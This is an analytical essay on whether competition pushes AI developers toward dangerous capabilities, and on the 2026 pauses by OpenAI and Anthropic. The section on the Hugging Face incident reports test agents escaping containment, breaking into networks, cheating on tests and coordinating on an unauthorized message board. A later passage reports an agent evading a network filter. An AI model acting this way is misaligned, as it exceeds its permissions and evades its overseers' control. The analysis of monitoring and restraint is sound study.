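On November 24, 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialized biology models usually do this work, and they still helped supply sequences and choose candidates in this case. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to each of five targets. UA.News reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026)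 that about 11% of the designs bound.

Many drugs begin with a protein that binds to a chosen target. The ability to design such proteins might also help someone design a toxin that attaches to human cells, or change a virus so that antibodies no longer recognize it. Specialists could already do some of this with their own tools. If a general model can do it on request, people with less training may be able to do it too. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is meant to identify a similar change.

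The rewards arrive slowly. At a success rate of 11%, a laboratory that tests twenty designs has about a 90% chance of getting at least one that binds, if the designs succeed independently. At a rate of 50%, it would need only four. This would be a great technical improvement, but it would save the laboratory just sixteen tests at the start of the project. Years of clinical trials would still follow, which is the delay that Kapoor and colleagues stress.

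New drugs have to go through clinical trials before they can be sold, but somebody who wanted to cause harm would not run trials. In biology, the danger may therefore come well before most of the money, which is the reverse of the order in the ladder. A developer looking only at the next few years of sales would have little reason to push its models further toward dangerous biology, though it might get there anyway by improving their general reasoning.

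### Automated AI research

Research automation fits the claim about steep gains much better. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, its core business plan. According to 虎嗅网, the prospectus also lists recursive self-improvement among the technology's risks, alongside weapons development, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

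The pretraining figures suggest how much a developer might gain by using this ability on its own next model. A developer that improved its models seven times as fast as a rival still working at the old pace would gain six months on that rival every month. In a market where customers leave a model within half a year, such a lead could be worth more than anything the developer now sells.

It is not clear that AI caused the acceleration METR measured. More computing power, better data or a few good human ideas could also have lowered the loss. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which puts the main effect in the future. A lower loss also has to lead to a product that people like before it can raise sales, and OpenAI's sales stalled despite its faster progress in 2026.

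Prospectuses are also written to sell shares, so Anthropic has an interest in describing recursive self-improvement as a source of large gains that it is well placed to capture. If it had already captured them, it would not have looked as evenly matched with its rivals as it did in 2026. The prospectus does establish that the company expects large gains from recursive self-improvement and is planning around them, and such an expectation is enough to draw a developer toward danger even if the gains never come.

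### Buyers who don't pay for the frontier

Many businesses seem content with models that are not the best available. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees in the House of Representatives reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among their examples. The chairs regard this trend as a security risk and had a reason to make it look large, but the reasons they give for it are ordinary commercial ones: the models are cheap, easy to customize and good enough.

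The best open-weight models are some months behind the frontier. A company that uses a model to answer customers' questions about late deliveries gains little if the model can also find unknown flaws in an operating system, and won't pay extra for that ability. Even the maker of a coding tool, whose customers care a lot about quality, can sometimes do without a frontier model.

Developers also make money in ways that depend little on capability. OpenAI told Forlini that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly". Advertisers pay to reach people, and a model doesn't reach more of them because it can run a laboratory or attack a network. Mowshowitz lists problems with data retention in Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models, among the reasons for the company's weaker third quarter. Business customers can care more about what happens to their data than about a few extra points on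 a test.

But cheap models may push a frontier developer to advance rather than make it more cautious, because they compete most directly with its older products. If a free model will match today's best within months, the developer can charge a high price only for what free models can't yet do, so it has to keep improving its own. Mills lists the need to keep customers from leaving for open-weight models among the pressures on the leading companies. Buyers who refuse to pay for frontier models reduce the reward for building the next one, but they also make it harder for the developer to rely on revenue from the last one.

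### What a dangerous capability costs

A developer whose model becomes dangerous may have to sell it to fewer people, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or pay for safeguards that its rivals don't need. Governments may also intervene. In early December 2026, according to a New York Times report summarized by Digg, the National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research after the companies told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. Mathematical discoveries that could break widely used codes are mostly a liability to a company that can't publish or sell them, even though they would be worth a fortune to a criminal.

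Restrictions like these reduce the temptation to take the next step. Under the stopping rule for a single developer, a developer worth $250 billion with a private loss of $1 trillion would accept a hazard of up to 17% for a step that doubled its business. If restrictions cut the gain to a fifth of its current business, it would accept at most about 4%.

Lawsuits are a less useful restraint, because they follow harm that has already happened. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has strong protections for young users. A chatbot could do these things without being near the danger threshold, and a weaker model might do them more often.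 Such cases therefore discourage carelessness with the public much more than they discourage building more capable models.

A developer bears these costs only if somebody notices the danger, so a skill that nobody thought to measure would add none until something went wrong.

### Losing ground by standing still

The evidence supports the claim that better models earn more, especially when they outperform a rival's at the work customers give them, but there is little evidence that each improvement earns more than the last. Rewards seem unlikely to rise fastest near dangerous capabilities in hacking and biology, where the most alarming skills have so far led to restrictions faster than sales. They could plausibly do so in automated AI research, but the evidence there is mainly companies' own expectations.

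The threshold account can survive this, because a developer compares the next step with what would happen if it stayed where it was. The stopping rule assumed that a developer that stood still would keep the whole value of its business, *V*. Real developers would lose part of it to rivals and free models. If standing still leaves only a fraction *k* of the value, a step that multiplies the business by *m* pays whenever the hazard is below

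(*m* − *k*)*V* / (*mV* + *L*)

where *L* is again the private loss from a catastrophe. Take the developer worth $250 billion with a private loss of $1 trillion, and suppose the next step adds nothing and merely keeps the business at its present size, so that *m* is 1. Under the old rule, it would tolerate no hazard at all. If standing still would halve its value, it will tolerate 10%.

Anthropic's spending commitments show why *k* might be low. EconoTimes reports that the company has promised to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and expects $451.6 billion of that to fall due by the end of 2030. This is about $108 billion a year, a third more than its run rate in October. Anthropic could cover the gap for some years with its cash and the proceeds of the share sale, and it could grow by selling its existing models to more people. But it has committed to spending that will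 require much larger sales than it has now.

Shareholders will expect the same, but they have limited power to insist on it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders control 50.1% of the ordinary votes, a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the directors, and the law requires the company to balance its owners' profits against the interests of others it affects. Anthropic's leaders could therefore accept slower growth if they thought the next step was too dangerous, though they would still have to pay for the computers.

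Based on the evidence from 2026, a rule against selling models' most advanced hacking or biological abilities to the general public would barely reduce developers' earnings. A limit on automated AI research could cost them far more, if the gains they expect from it are real.

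## Whether the danger point can be located, and whether knowing it helps

The obvious place to set a limit on AI is just short of the danger threshold, but nobody can look for the real threshold by trial and error. Countries face a similar problem with climate change, because they may be close to a tipping point they can't see. Economists who study that problem have created harmless thresholds in the laboratory to see how people behave near them.

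### The poker chip experiments

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pool. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid 5 cents to each member of the group, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, everybody lost €15. Each student also had €20 that they couldn't spend, so that nobody would lose their own money. Before buying chips, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

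Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Each of the ten students in a group would take home €32.50 if they all gave 15 chips, and €16 if nobody gave anything. Eight of these ten groups avoided the catastrophe. The other two failed because one student in each gave far less than they had pledged.

For ten other groups, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerized wheel picked it after the students had chosen how much to give. None of these groups avoided the catastrophe. They gave an average of 77 chips, and only one gave enough to have any chance of success, a 7% chance.

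Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have the same effect. When the threshold was 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. When both the threshold and the loss were uncertain, all ten failed. In total, 18 of the 20 groups that knew the threshold avoided catastrophe, compared with none of the 20 that didn't know it.

A student who knows that the threshold is 150, and expects the other nine to give 135 between them, can prevent the catastrophe by giving 15. This leaves the student with €32.50, while giving nothing leaves €22.75. If the others give nothing, one student can't reach 150 alone and does best by giving nothing too. The students were therefore in an assurance game, and they used their proposals and pledges to coordinate on the better equilibrium. The theory behind this, which Barrett sets out in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*,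 is that countries that know the threshold can keep to an agreement without punishing anyone for breaking it, because the threat of catastrophe is enough to deter them.

When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, no single chip was decisive. Once the pool has reached 100, another expensive chip costs its buyer €1. It pays the buyer back 5 cents and lowers the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which is worth another 15 cents. The chip is therefore worth 20 cents to the buyer but €2 to the group. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because all ten would be better off if everyone gave 20 chips, but each does better by keeping the money. Only 18% of these students gave as much as they had pledged.

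### How exact the knowledge has to be

The range from 100 to 200 is very wide. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tried narrower ones, with the same prices and the same €15 loss:

| Threshold | What an extra €1 chip is worth to its buyer | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
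|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Can decide the outcome | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 for certain; the others had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably describe the same groups. The new evidence is in the middle three rows.

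Cooperation collapses between the second row and the third, where an extra chip stops being worth its price. In general, the good equilibrium exists only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than

*X* / (*c* − *b*)

where *X* is the loss from a catastrophe, *c* is the price of an expensive chip and *b* is what each chip pays back to its buyer. Here that is 15/0.95, or 15.8 chips, so the students had to know the threshold to within about 5% either way. Halving the uncertainty from 100 chips to 50 would have achieved almost nothing.

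Barrett and Dannenberg therefore doubt that early warnings of a climate tipping point will make negotiations succeed. The warnings may not come, or may be false alarms. Even accurate ones may come too late for countries to do much.

### When an unknown threshold makes people careful

The students chose only once, but *Threatening thresholds* (Diekert, 2017) considers several users who draw fresh water from a reservoir and can take a little more every year. If they take too much, salt water gets in and ruins the reservoir for good. They don't know how much is too much, but they know that the amount they have taken so far is safe.

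If they take more and nothing happens, they learn that the new amount is safe, but not how close they are to the limit. Diekert compares this to blowing up a balloon, which gives no sign of when it will burst.

Diekert finds that users in this situation will experiment once or never. If they will eventually reach a given level, the chance of ruin on the way is the same whether they take one step or ten, so they may as well take one now and enjoy the extra water sooner. If the reservoir survives, they stay at the new level. They take a smaller step if they can already draw a lot of water safely, because they have more to lose and less to gain. They take no step at all if the amount they can safely draw is above a certain threshold.

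For example, suppose that users can draw at most 100 units a year, that the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and that each unit is as valuable as the last. They value next year's water at 90% of this year's. Diekert's formulas then give these chances that the users ruin the reservoir:

| Units a year already known to be safe | One user | Two users | Ten users |
|---|---|---|---|
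| 0 | 56% | 61% | 100% |
| 20 | 43% | 49% | 93% |
| 40 | 22% | 28% | 72% |
| 60 | 0% | 0% | 31% |
| 80 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Extra users increase the risk because each user keeps all the additional water it draws but bears only part of the loss. These figures are for the careful equilibrium. There is always another equilibrium, in which everyone drains the reservoir at once because everyone else is doing so.

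An unknown threshold can therefore keep people where they are if they are already doing well. On Yudkowsky and Soares's ladder, a richer developer tolerates more risk because each rung multiplies whatever the developer has, whereas somebody who already draws 60 units from the reservoir can gain at most 40 more. OpenAI's improvements in 2026 multiplied its revenue by less than earlier ones had, which makes its situation more like the reservoir. But Diekert's users keep their water if they stop increasing their use, while an AI developer that stops improving its models may lose most of its customers to newer ones within months.

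### Students and companies

The students' success rates are weak evidence about AI companies, but the comparison between groups is more useful. Every group had the same prices and the same chance to talk, yet cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. The students' dislike of risk made no measurable difference. Companies face the same change in incentives, so an uncertain threshold should at least make them less likely to cooperate.

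AI developers are worse off than the students in some ways. The students knew the range in which the danger point could lie and that every value in it was equally likely, whereas nobody knows either of these things about AI. A generous student could also make up for a mean one by buying more chips, but if any one developer can cause the catastrophe, as in Polborn's contest, the others can't make up for its recklessness by being more careful.

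In other ways developers have it easier than the students did. There are fewer of them, they can talk for years, and they can check on one another. They also have far more to lose. If a catastrophe had cost each student €100 instead of €15, the formula would have allowed a range of 105 chips, and even the students who knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 could have had a good equilibrium. People who believe a mistake would kill them might therefore cooperate without knowing where the danger is. But they would have to feel that loss as keenly as the students felt the loss of €15, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they do.

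### How evaluators test for dangerous skills

A developer can't test directly for the danger threshold, because a test that found it might set off the catastrophe. Evaluators test for policy thresholds instead. Hacking is the easiest dangerous skill to test for, since it is usually obvious whether a model has broken into a system.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, first tests a model's hacking skills one at a time, in separate exercises. On the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time a year later. A real attack takes dozens of steps, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to break into. An early one represented a small, weakly defended company and required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview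 became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

AISI then spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy. It had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both of those OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

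| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The test had important limits. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so members of the public could not expect the same help. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a well-staffed company might have noticed an intruder during those 15 hours. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Even so, the older model failed, so the newer ones must be much better at this kind of attack.

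Other tests of the same two generations show a less abrupt change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

The results are compatible because a model must get through every stage of a long attack to complete it. Steady improvement at each stage can therefore produce a sudden jump in completed attacks, as in the earlier example of a twenty-step job. The jump is more than an artifact of the test, since a thief who gets through 29 of 30 stages may steal nothing.

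### Stopping just short of a line

A developer that wants to stop just short of a threshold has to predict what its next model will be able to do. Suppose the danger begins at a score of 100 on some test and the current model scores 80. If the next model is equally likely to gain anything from 5 to 35 points, there is a 50% chance that it will already be above 100 when the developer first tests it. To reduce that chance to 5%, the developer would have to stop at about 66, which would leave a third of the safe range unused while its rivals used more of theirs.

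Forecasts of AI's hacking skills have been too inaccurate to justify a small safety margin. AISI measures those skills partly by the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then surpassed the projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, task length would grow 2.8-fold under the first estimate and 5.9-fold under the second. A forecast that is off by a factor of two is much less accurate than the 5% accuracy Barrett and Dannenberg's students needed, although the two scales aren't directly comparable.

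Developers can shorten the steps by testing a model several times during training, but this helps only if the tests remain hard enough. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that models were improving faster than evaluators could build tests. Once a model passes every test, evaluators can't tell how far past the line it is. A failed test can mislead too, because the model might succeed with more time or better tools. AISI's February estimate, for example, applied to models that were limited in how much text they could read and write.

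If the danger comes from criminals using the model, a developer can overshoot the danger point and still recover by not releasing the model. Withholding release doesn't work if the model can cause harm while the developer is testing it.

### The Hugging Face incident as a warning

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models inside its own systems. The models were meant to stay there, but they got onto the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were mostly trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers.

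About 700 agents, which are copies of models working by themselves, attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and files on an unauthorized message board. These figures come from a METR investigation reported in Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data, but calls it a "warning shot". Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes it as a shock that changed how researchers and executives think about safety.

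The model mainly responsible was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol below its Critical threshold for hacking, and it never solved Zero Energy. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but this suggests that serious trouble can begin below the highest policy threshold. Hundreds of agents working together may also be able to do things that a test of one agent would not reveal.

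Amodei concedes that the incident is easy to dismiss, because nobody was hurt and it did little economic damage. He treats it as a warning because he separates what the agents could do from what they were willing to do. They attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He thinks a future group that behaved as badly but was more capable could cause a catastrophe, and he worries that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Similar but milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own, so he thinks every developer should act as if this one had happened to it.

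The figure of six to twelve months is a guess, and the argument depends on agents' behaviour improving more slowly than their abilities. OpenAI traced part of the problem to training that had rewarded cheating, which it may be able to correct. But the incident was a survivable accident that provided information about the danger, and Diekert's water users never get one.

A calculation shows how useful such information could be. Suppose a developer thinks its methods are equally likely to be sound, with a 1% hazard at the next step, or weak, with a 10% hazard. It expects a near miss half the time if the methods are weak and a tenth of the time if they are sound. It initially estimates the hazard at 5.5%. After a near miss, the chance that its methods are weak rises to 83% and the estimated hazard to 8.5%. After a quiet period, the estimated hazard falls to 4.2%.

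Near misses also make small steps more useful. Taking ten small steps is safer than taking one large one only if the developer learns something along the way, and a developer that had a near miss at the fourth step could stop there. But somebody has to recognize the warning. An OpenAI team had seen signs of the agents' unauthorized communication in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know the extent of that communication. Yudkowsky's objection also still applies, since an AI much more capable than these agents might cause a disaster without warning.

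### If there is no single danger point

The danger may not begin at any particular level of capability. Irregular's results suggest that models' hacking skills improve unevenly, with large gains on some tasks and none on others. A model that makes break-ins easier could cause more and more of them without ever causing a catastrophe.

The danger also depends on safeguards. In one set of OpenAI tests, people tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the more capable model was less likely to help an attacker. But 8.5% of the requests still got through, and someone who made ten independent attempts at that rate would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI watches for risky accounts and restricts them further, which should make repeated attempts harder.

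Safeguards like these work only until anyone can download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards. The Decoder reported in 2026 that open-weight models had matched the hacking performance of the best models from four months earlier, at a fraction of the cost, though it was unclear whether they would keep up with that April's large gains. If they do, companies will be able to control access to each new capability for only a few months. After that, the danger will depend on the resilience that Kapoor and colleagues stress.

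Some models of the race fit better than others if danger increases gradually. These include the prisoner's dilemma account, which does not require a threshold, and Amodei's view that the risk depends on how carefully each company works.

The threshold account changes more if there is no fatal final step, because developers then suffer some of the consequences of their mistakes as they go and can learn from them. They are still tempted to take the next step if other people bear most of the harm. In Polborn's contest, developers would still accept some risk to get ahead, but if each company added its own share of the harm, caution would no longer be wasted.

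In an arms race, limited disasters could show governments how dangerous the technology is before it ruins them, and each might then more easily believe that its rival wants to slow down. But gradual danger can also make cooperation harder. The students cooperated because a known threshold made each contribution decisive, whereas if each step does only a little more damage than the last, it isn't obvious which one to refuse.

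Gradual harm also undermines Diekert's conclusion that people should experiment once or never. If a small overshoot does much less damage than a large one, small steps can make sense even when nobody knows where the damage begins.

Each of these possibilities can be true of a different danger. Cybercrime will probably grow gradually and depend on defences. Recursive self-improvement could have a sharp threshold if AI that needs a little human help improves slowly and AI that needs none improves very fast. Evidence that hacking is manageable would then be weak evidence that automating AI research is safe.

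Developers could still agree to stop at a policy threshold without knowing where the danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted scientists to identify their threshold because countries wouldn't believe in one that politicians had chosen. AI companies' thresholds have the same weakness. OpenAI released Astra after finding that it had passed the Critical threshold, and no catastrophe has followed, so OpenAI's rivals have no reason to fear crossing the threshold itself. They would need another reason to stop there. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, gave countries one by restricting trade with those outside the agreement.

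## Whether developers hold back, and what makes it easier

No agreement like the Montreal Protocol makes AI developers stop at a policy threshold. Even so, OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026 and held back a model it had already trained, and in November Anthropic delayed work on its next one. Developers in a prisoner's dilemma would do none of this unless something had changed their payoffs. How far these decisions count against the view that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma depends on what the developers gave up and what prompted them to hold back.

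### Promises that depend on rivals

Both companies' written policies make their caution depend partly on their rivals'. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025, if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It also promises that the change won't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and that its safeguards will stay stronger than the rival's. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) attributes the clause to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly.

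Anthropic once pledged to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, it withdrew that pledge in February 2026, arguing that the world becomes less safe if one developer stops while its rivals race ahead. Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay mainly when competitors with comparable models have already contained the danger.

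A threat to match a careless rival can encourage restraint if the game has more than one round. In the prisoner's dilemma between developers A and B, a developer that pushed on alone earned 12 points instead of 10. If its rival then pushes on too in every later round, each developer gets 6 points a round instead of 10. The first to push on therefore gains 2 points once and loses 4 in each later round. If each round has more than a one in three chance of being followed by another, the expected loss is larger than the gain.

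A clause that lets a company lower its safety standards if a competitor releases a dangerous model can deter competitors from doing so. The threat stops working if a developer thinks the next model will decide the race, because it then expects that competitors will have no later chance to punish it. Recursive self-improvement makes that belief more likely. The clauses can also spread recklessness, because if one developer releases a dangerous model anyway, every company with such a clause may lower its own standards.

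In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start helping any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would have to decide for itself whether any rival qualified.

### The staff letter

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed "a global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on arms control for intermediate-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, 1,224 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means slowing capability gains, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up.

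The letter, reprinted in full in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warns that AI may soon automate AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control. It says every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". It asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, but doesn't yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the ability to have one later (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

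Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. By one count that Mowshowitz quotes, the signatories included 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Elon Musk's xAI was absent.

Nate Soares thought the letter was too mild. He wrote that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, it would be closed immediately, and nobody would begin a statement about it by promising better commutes. Mowshowitz replied that the letter was deliberately vague, which allowed people with very different fears to sign it.

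Signing required little of the companies, and the letter is consistent with both of the simple games. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would want a government to force everyone to slow down, while one in an assurance game would mainly want proof that the others were slowing. The "technical and governance tools" requested in the letter could provide either the enforcement or the proof.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it held back

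OpenAI was the first to hold back. After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, says the new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers.

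The delay mostly affected models that customers had not yet seen. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to ship new models soon and that the pause would affect later releases, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The largest run restarted on August 28, and Astra went on sale the following week.

Anthropic did not slow down when OpenAI did. It pointed to a 186-page report on the risks of its own models and said it had no need to pause while its safeguards held. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were taking precautions, "but neither is stopping". A rival in a prisoner's dilemma would also have carried on, though Anthropic's stated reason was confidence in its safeguards, not fear of falling behind.

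OpenAI's second pause followed a smaller accident. On September 20, an agent in training got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and staff stopped the work about two and a half hours later, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. It permanently abandoned the affected training run, but ChatGPT and its other products kept working, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

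During that pause OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads its work on safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that persistence against unauthorized behaviour, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

This is the best evidence from 2026 that a developer can refuse a step it has incentives to take. OpenAI had already paid to train the model, and Soares expected customers to reward persistence and developers to keep adding it. The company acted even though no outsider had been harmed. But the refusal was short and ended in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

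On the day it confirmed the delay, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document a frontier model's safety before continuing to train it by reinforcement learning. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because AI, unlike an aircraft, can bring surprises at each new level of capability.

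### Amodei's plan

On September 12, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei published his first essay on pacing. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when some people were already asking for one, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Models can now deceive, cheat and attack computer networks, so researchers can learn from them. Amodei believes "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger.

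He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators employee-like access to check how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within 24 hours, according to Martin. Altman had already talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, and he promised to admit evaluators too. Musk's support was more surprising because xAI was absent from the July letter, but agreeing that everyone should slow down is easier than slowing down. Parekh (2026) recalls in *AI* that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, disagreed.

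In his November essay, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for a law covering only companies at or near the frontier. The law would have five parts:

- A company would have to assess the risks whenever it starts to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government testers or licensed outsiders would test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
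- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do.
- A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies could not train or release models above certain capability levels without matching gains in safety and security.

Anthropic also announced steps of its own, which Parekh says Amodei called experiments rather than permanent commitments. It postponed pretraining of its next model from November until at least January. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect misuse. It is moving more than 100 people who build models into safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models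 more capable, though safety researchers can use it immediately.

### What a speed limit would do

A waiting period limits how often AI can improve itself. If each model has to help build the next, and nobody can use it for that purpose for 90 days, there can be at most four generations a year. A 60-day wait would allow six, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 26.

At present a 14-day wait slows development very little, because new generations of models arrive months apart and researchers can keep using the older model in the meantime. If a generation takes 90 days to build, the wait lengthens the cycle to at most 104 days. But if AI reduced the work to ten days, the same wait would more than double the cycle, to 24 days. The rule would therefore matter most if recursive self-improvement took off, which is also when developers would be most tempted to break it.

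The limit applies to the number of steps, not their size. A company could make one large leap and then wait 90 days. It could also make many small improvements and argue that none of the resulting models was "significantly" more capable. Regulators would need a measure of progress to catch this, and Parekh notes that Amodei gives OpenAI credit for its new measure, which is based on pretraining loss.

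### What restraint cost

None of the pauses lasted long:

| Act of restraint | How long it lasted | What prompted it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | The Hugging Face incident | Delayed research and more computing for monitoring |
| OpenAI held back its largest run | Until August 28 | The incident and Astra's hacking ability | Delayed later versions of Astra |
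| OpenAI stopped training its strongest models | September 20 to October 1 | An agent that reached the internet | 11 days and one abandoned run |
| OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Until a successor came out in November | The company's own tests | Weeks of sales |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining | At least six weeks, until January | No incident, according to Amodei | A large part of any lead |
| Anthropic stopped general release of frontier models | Until its classifiers improve | Weak protection against misuse | Sales of new models |

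Both of OpenAI's training pauses came after its agents escaped. These pauses show that developers respond to near misses, but they are poor evidence that a developer will stop before it reaches an unknown danger threshold, because the first accident beyond that threshold could be catastrophic. Amodei calls Anthropic's delay proactive, which would make it better evidence of foresight, but it came four months after the Hugging Face incident and after similar, milder accidents at Anthropic itself.

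It is hard to tell whether rivals gained when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. Just afterward, in October, Anthropic's annualized sales rose by $10 billion while OpenAI's stayed at about $50 billion. Holding back the model may have driven customers away, but it probably wasn't the main reason OpenAI's sales stalled, because they did not recover when GPT-6.2 came out.

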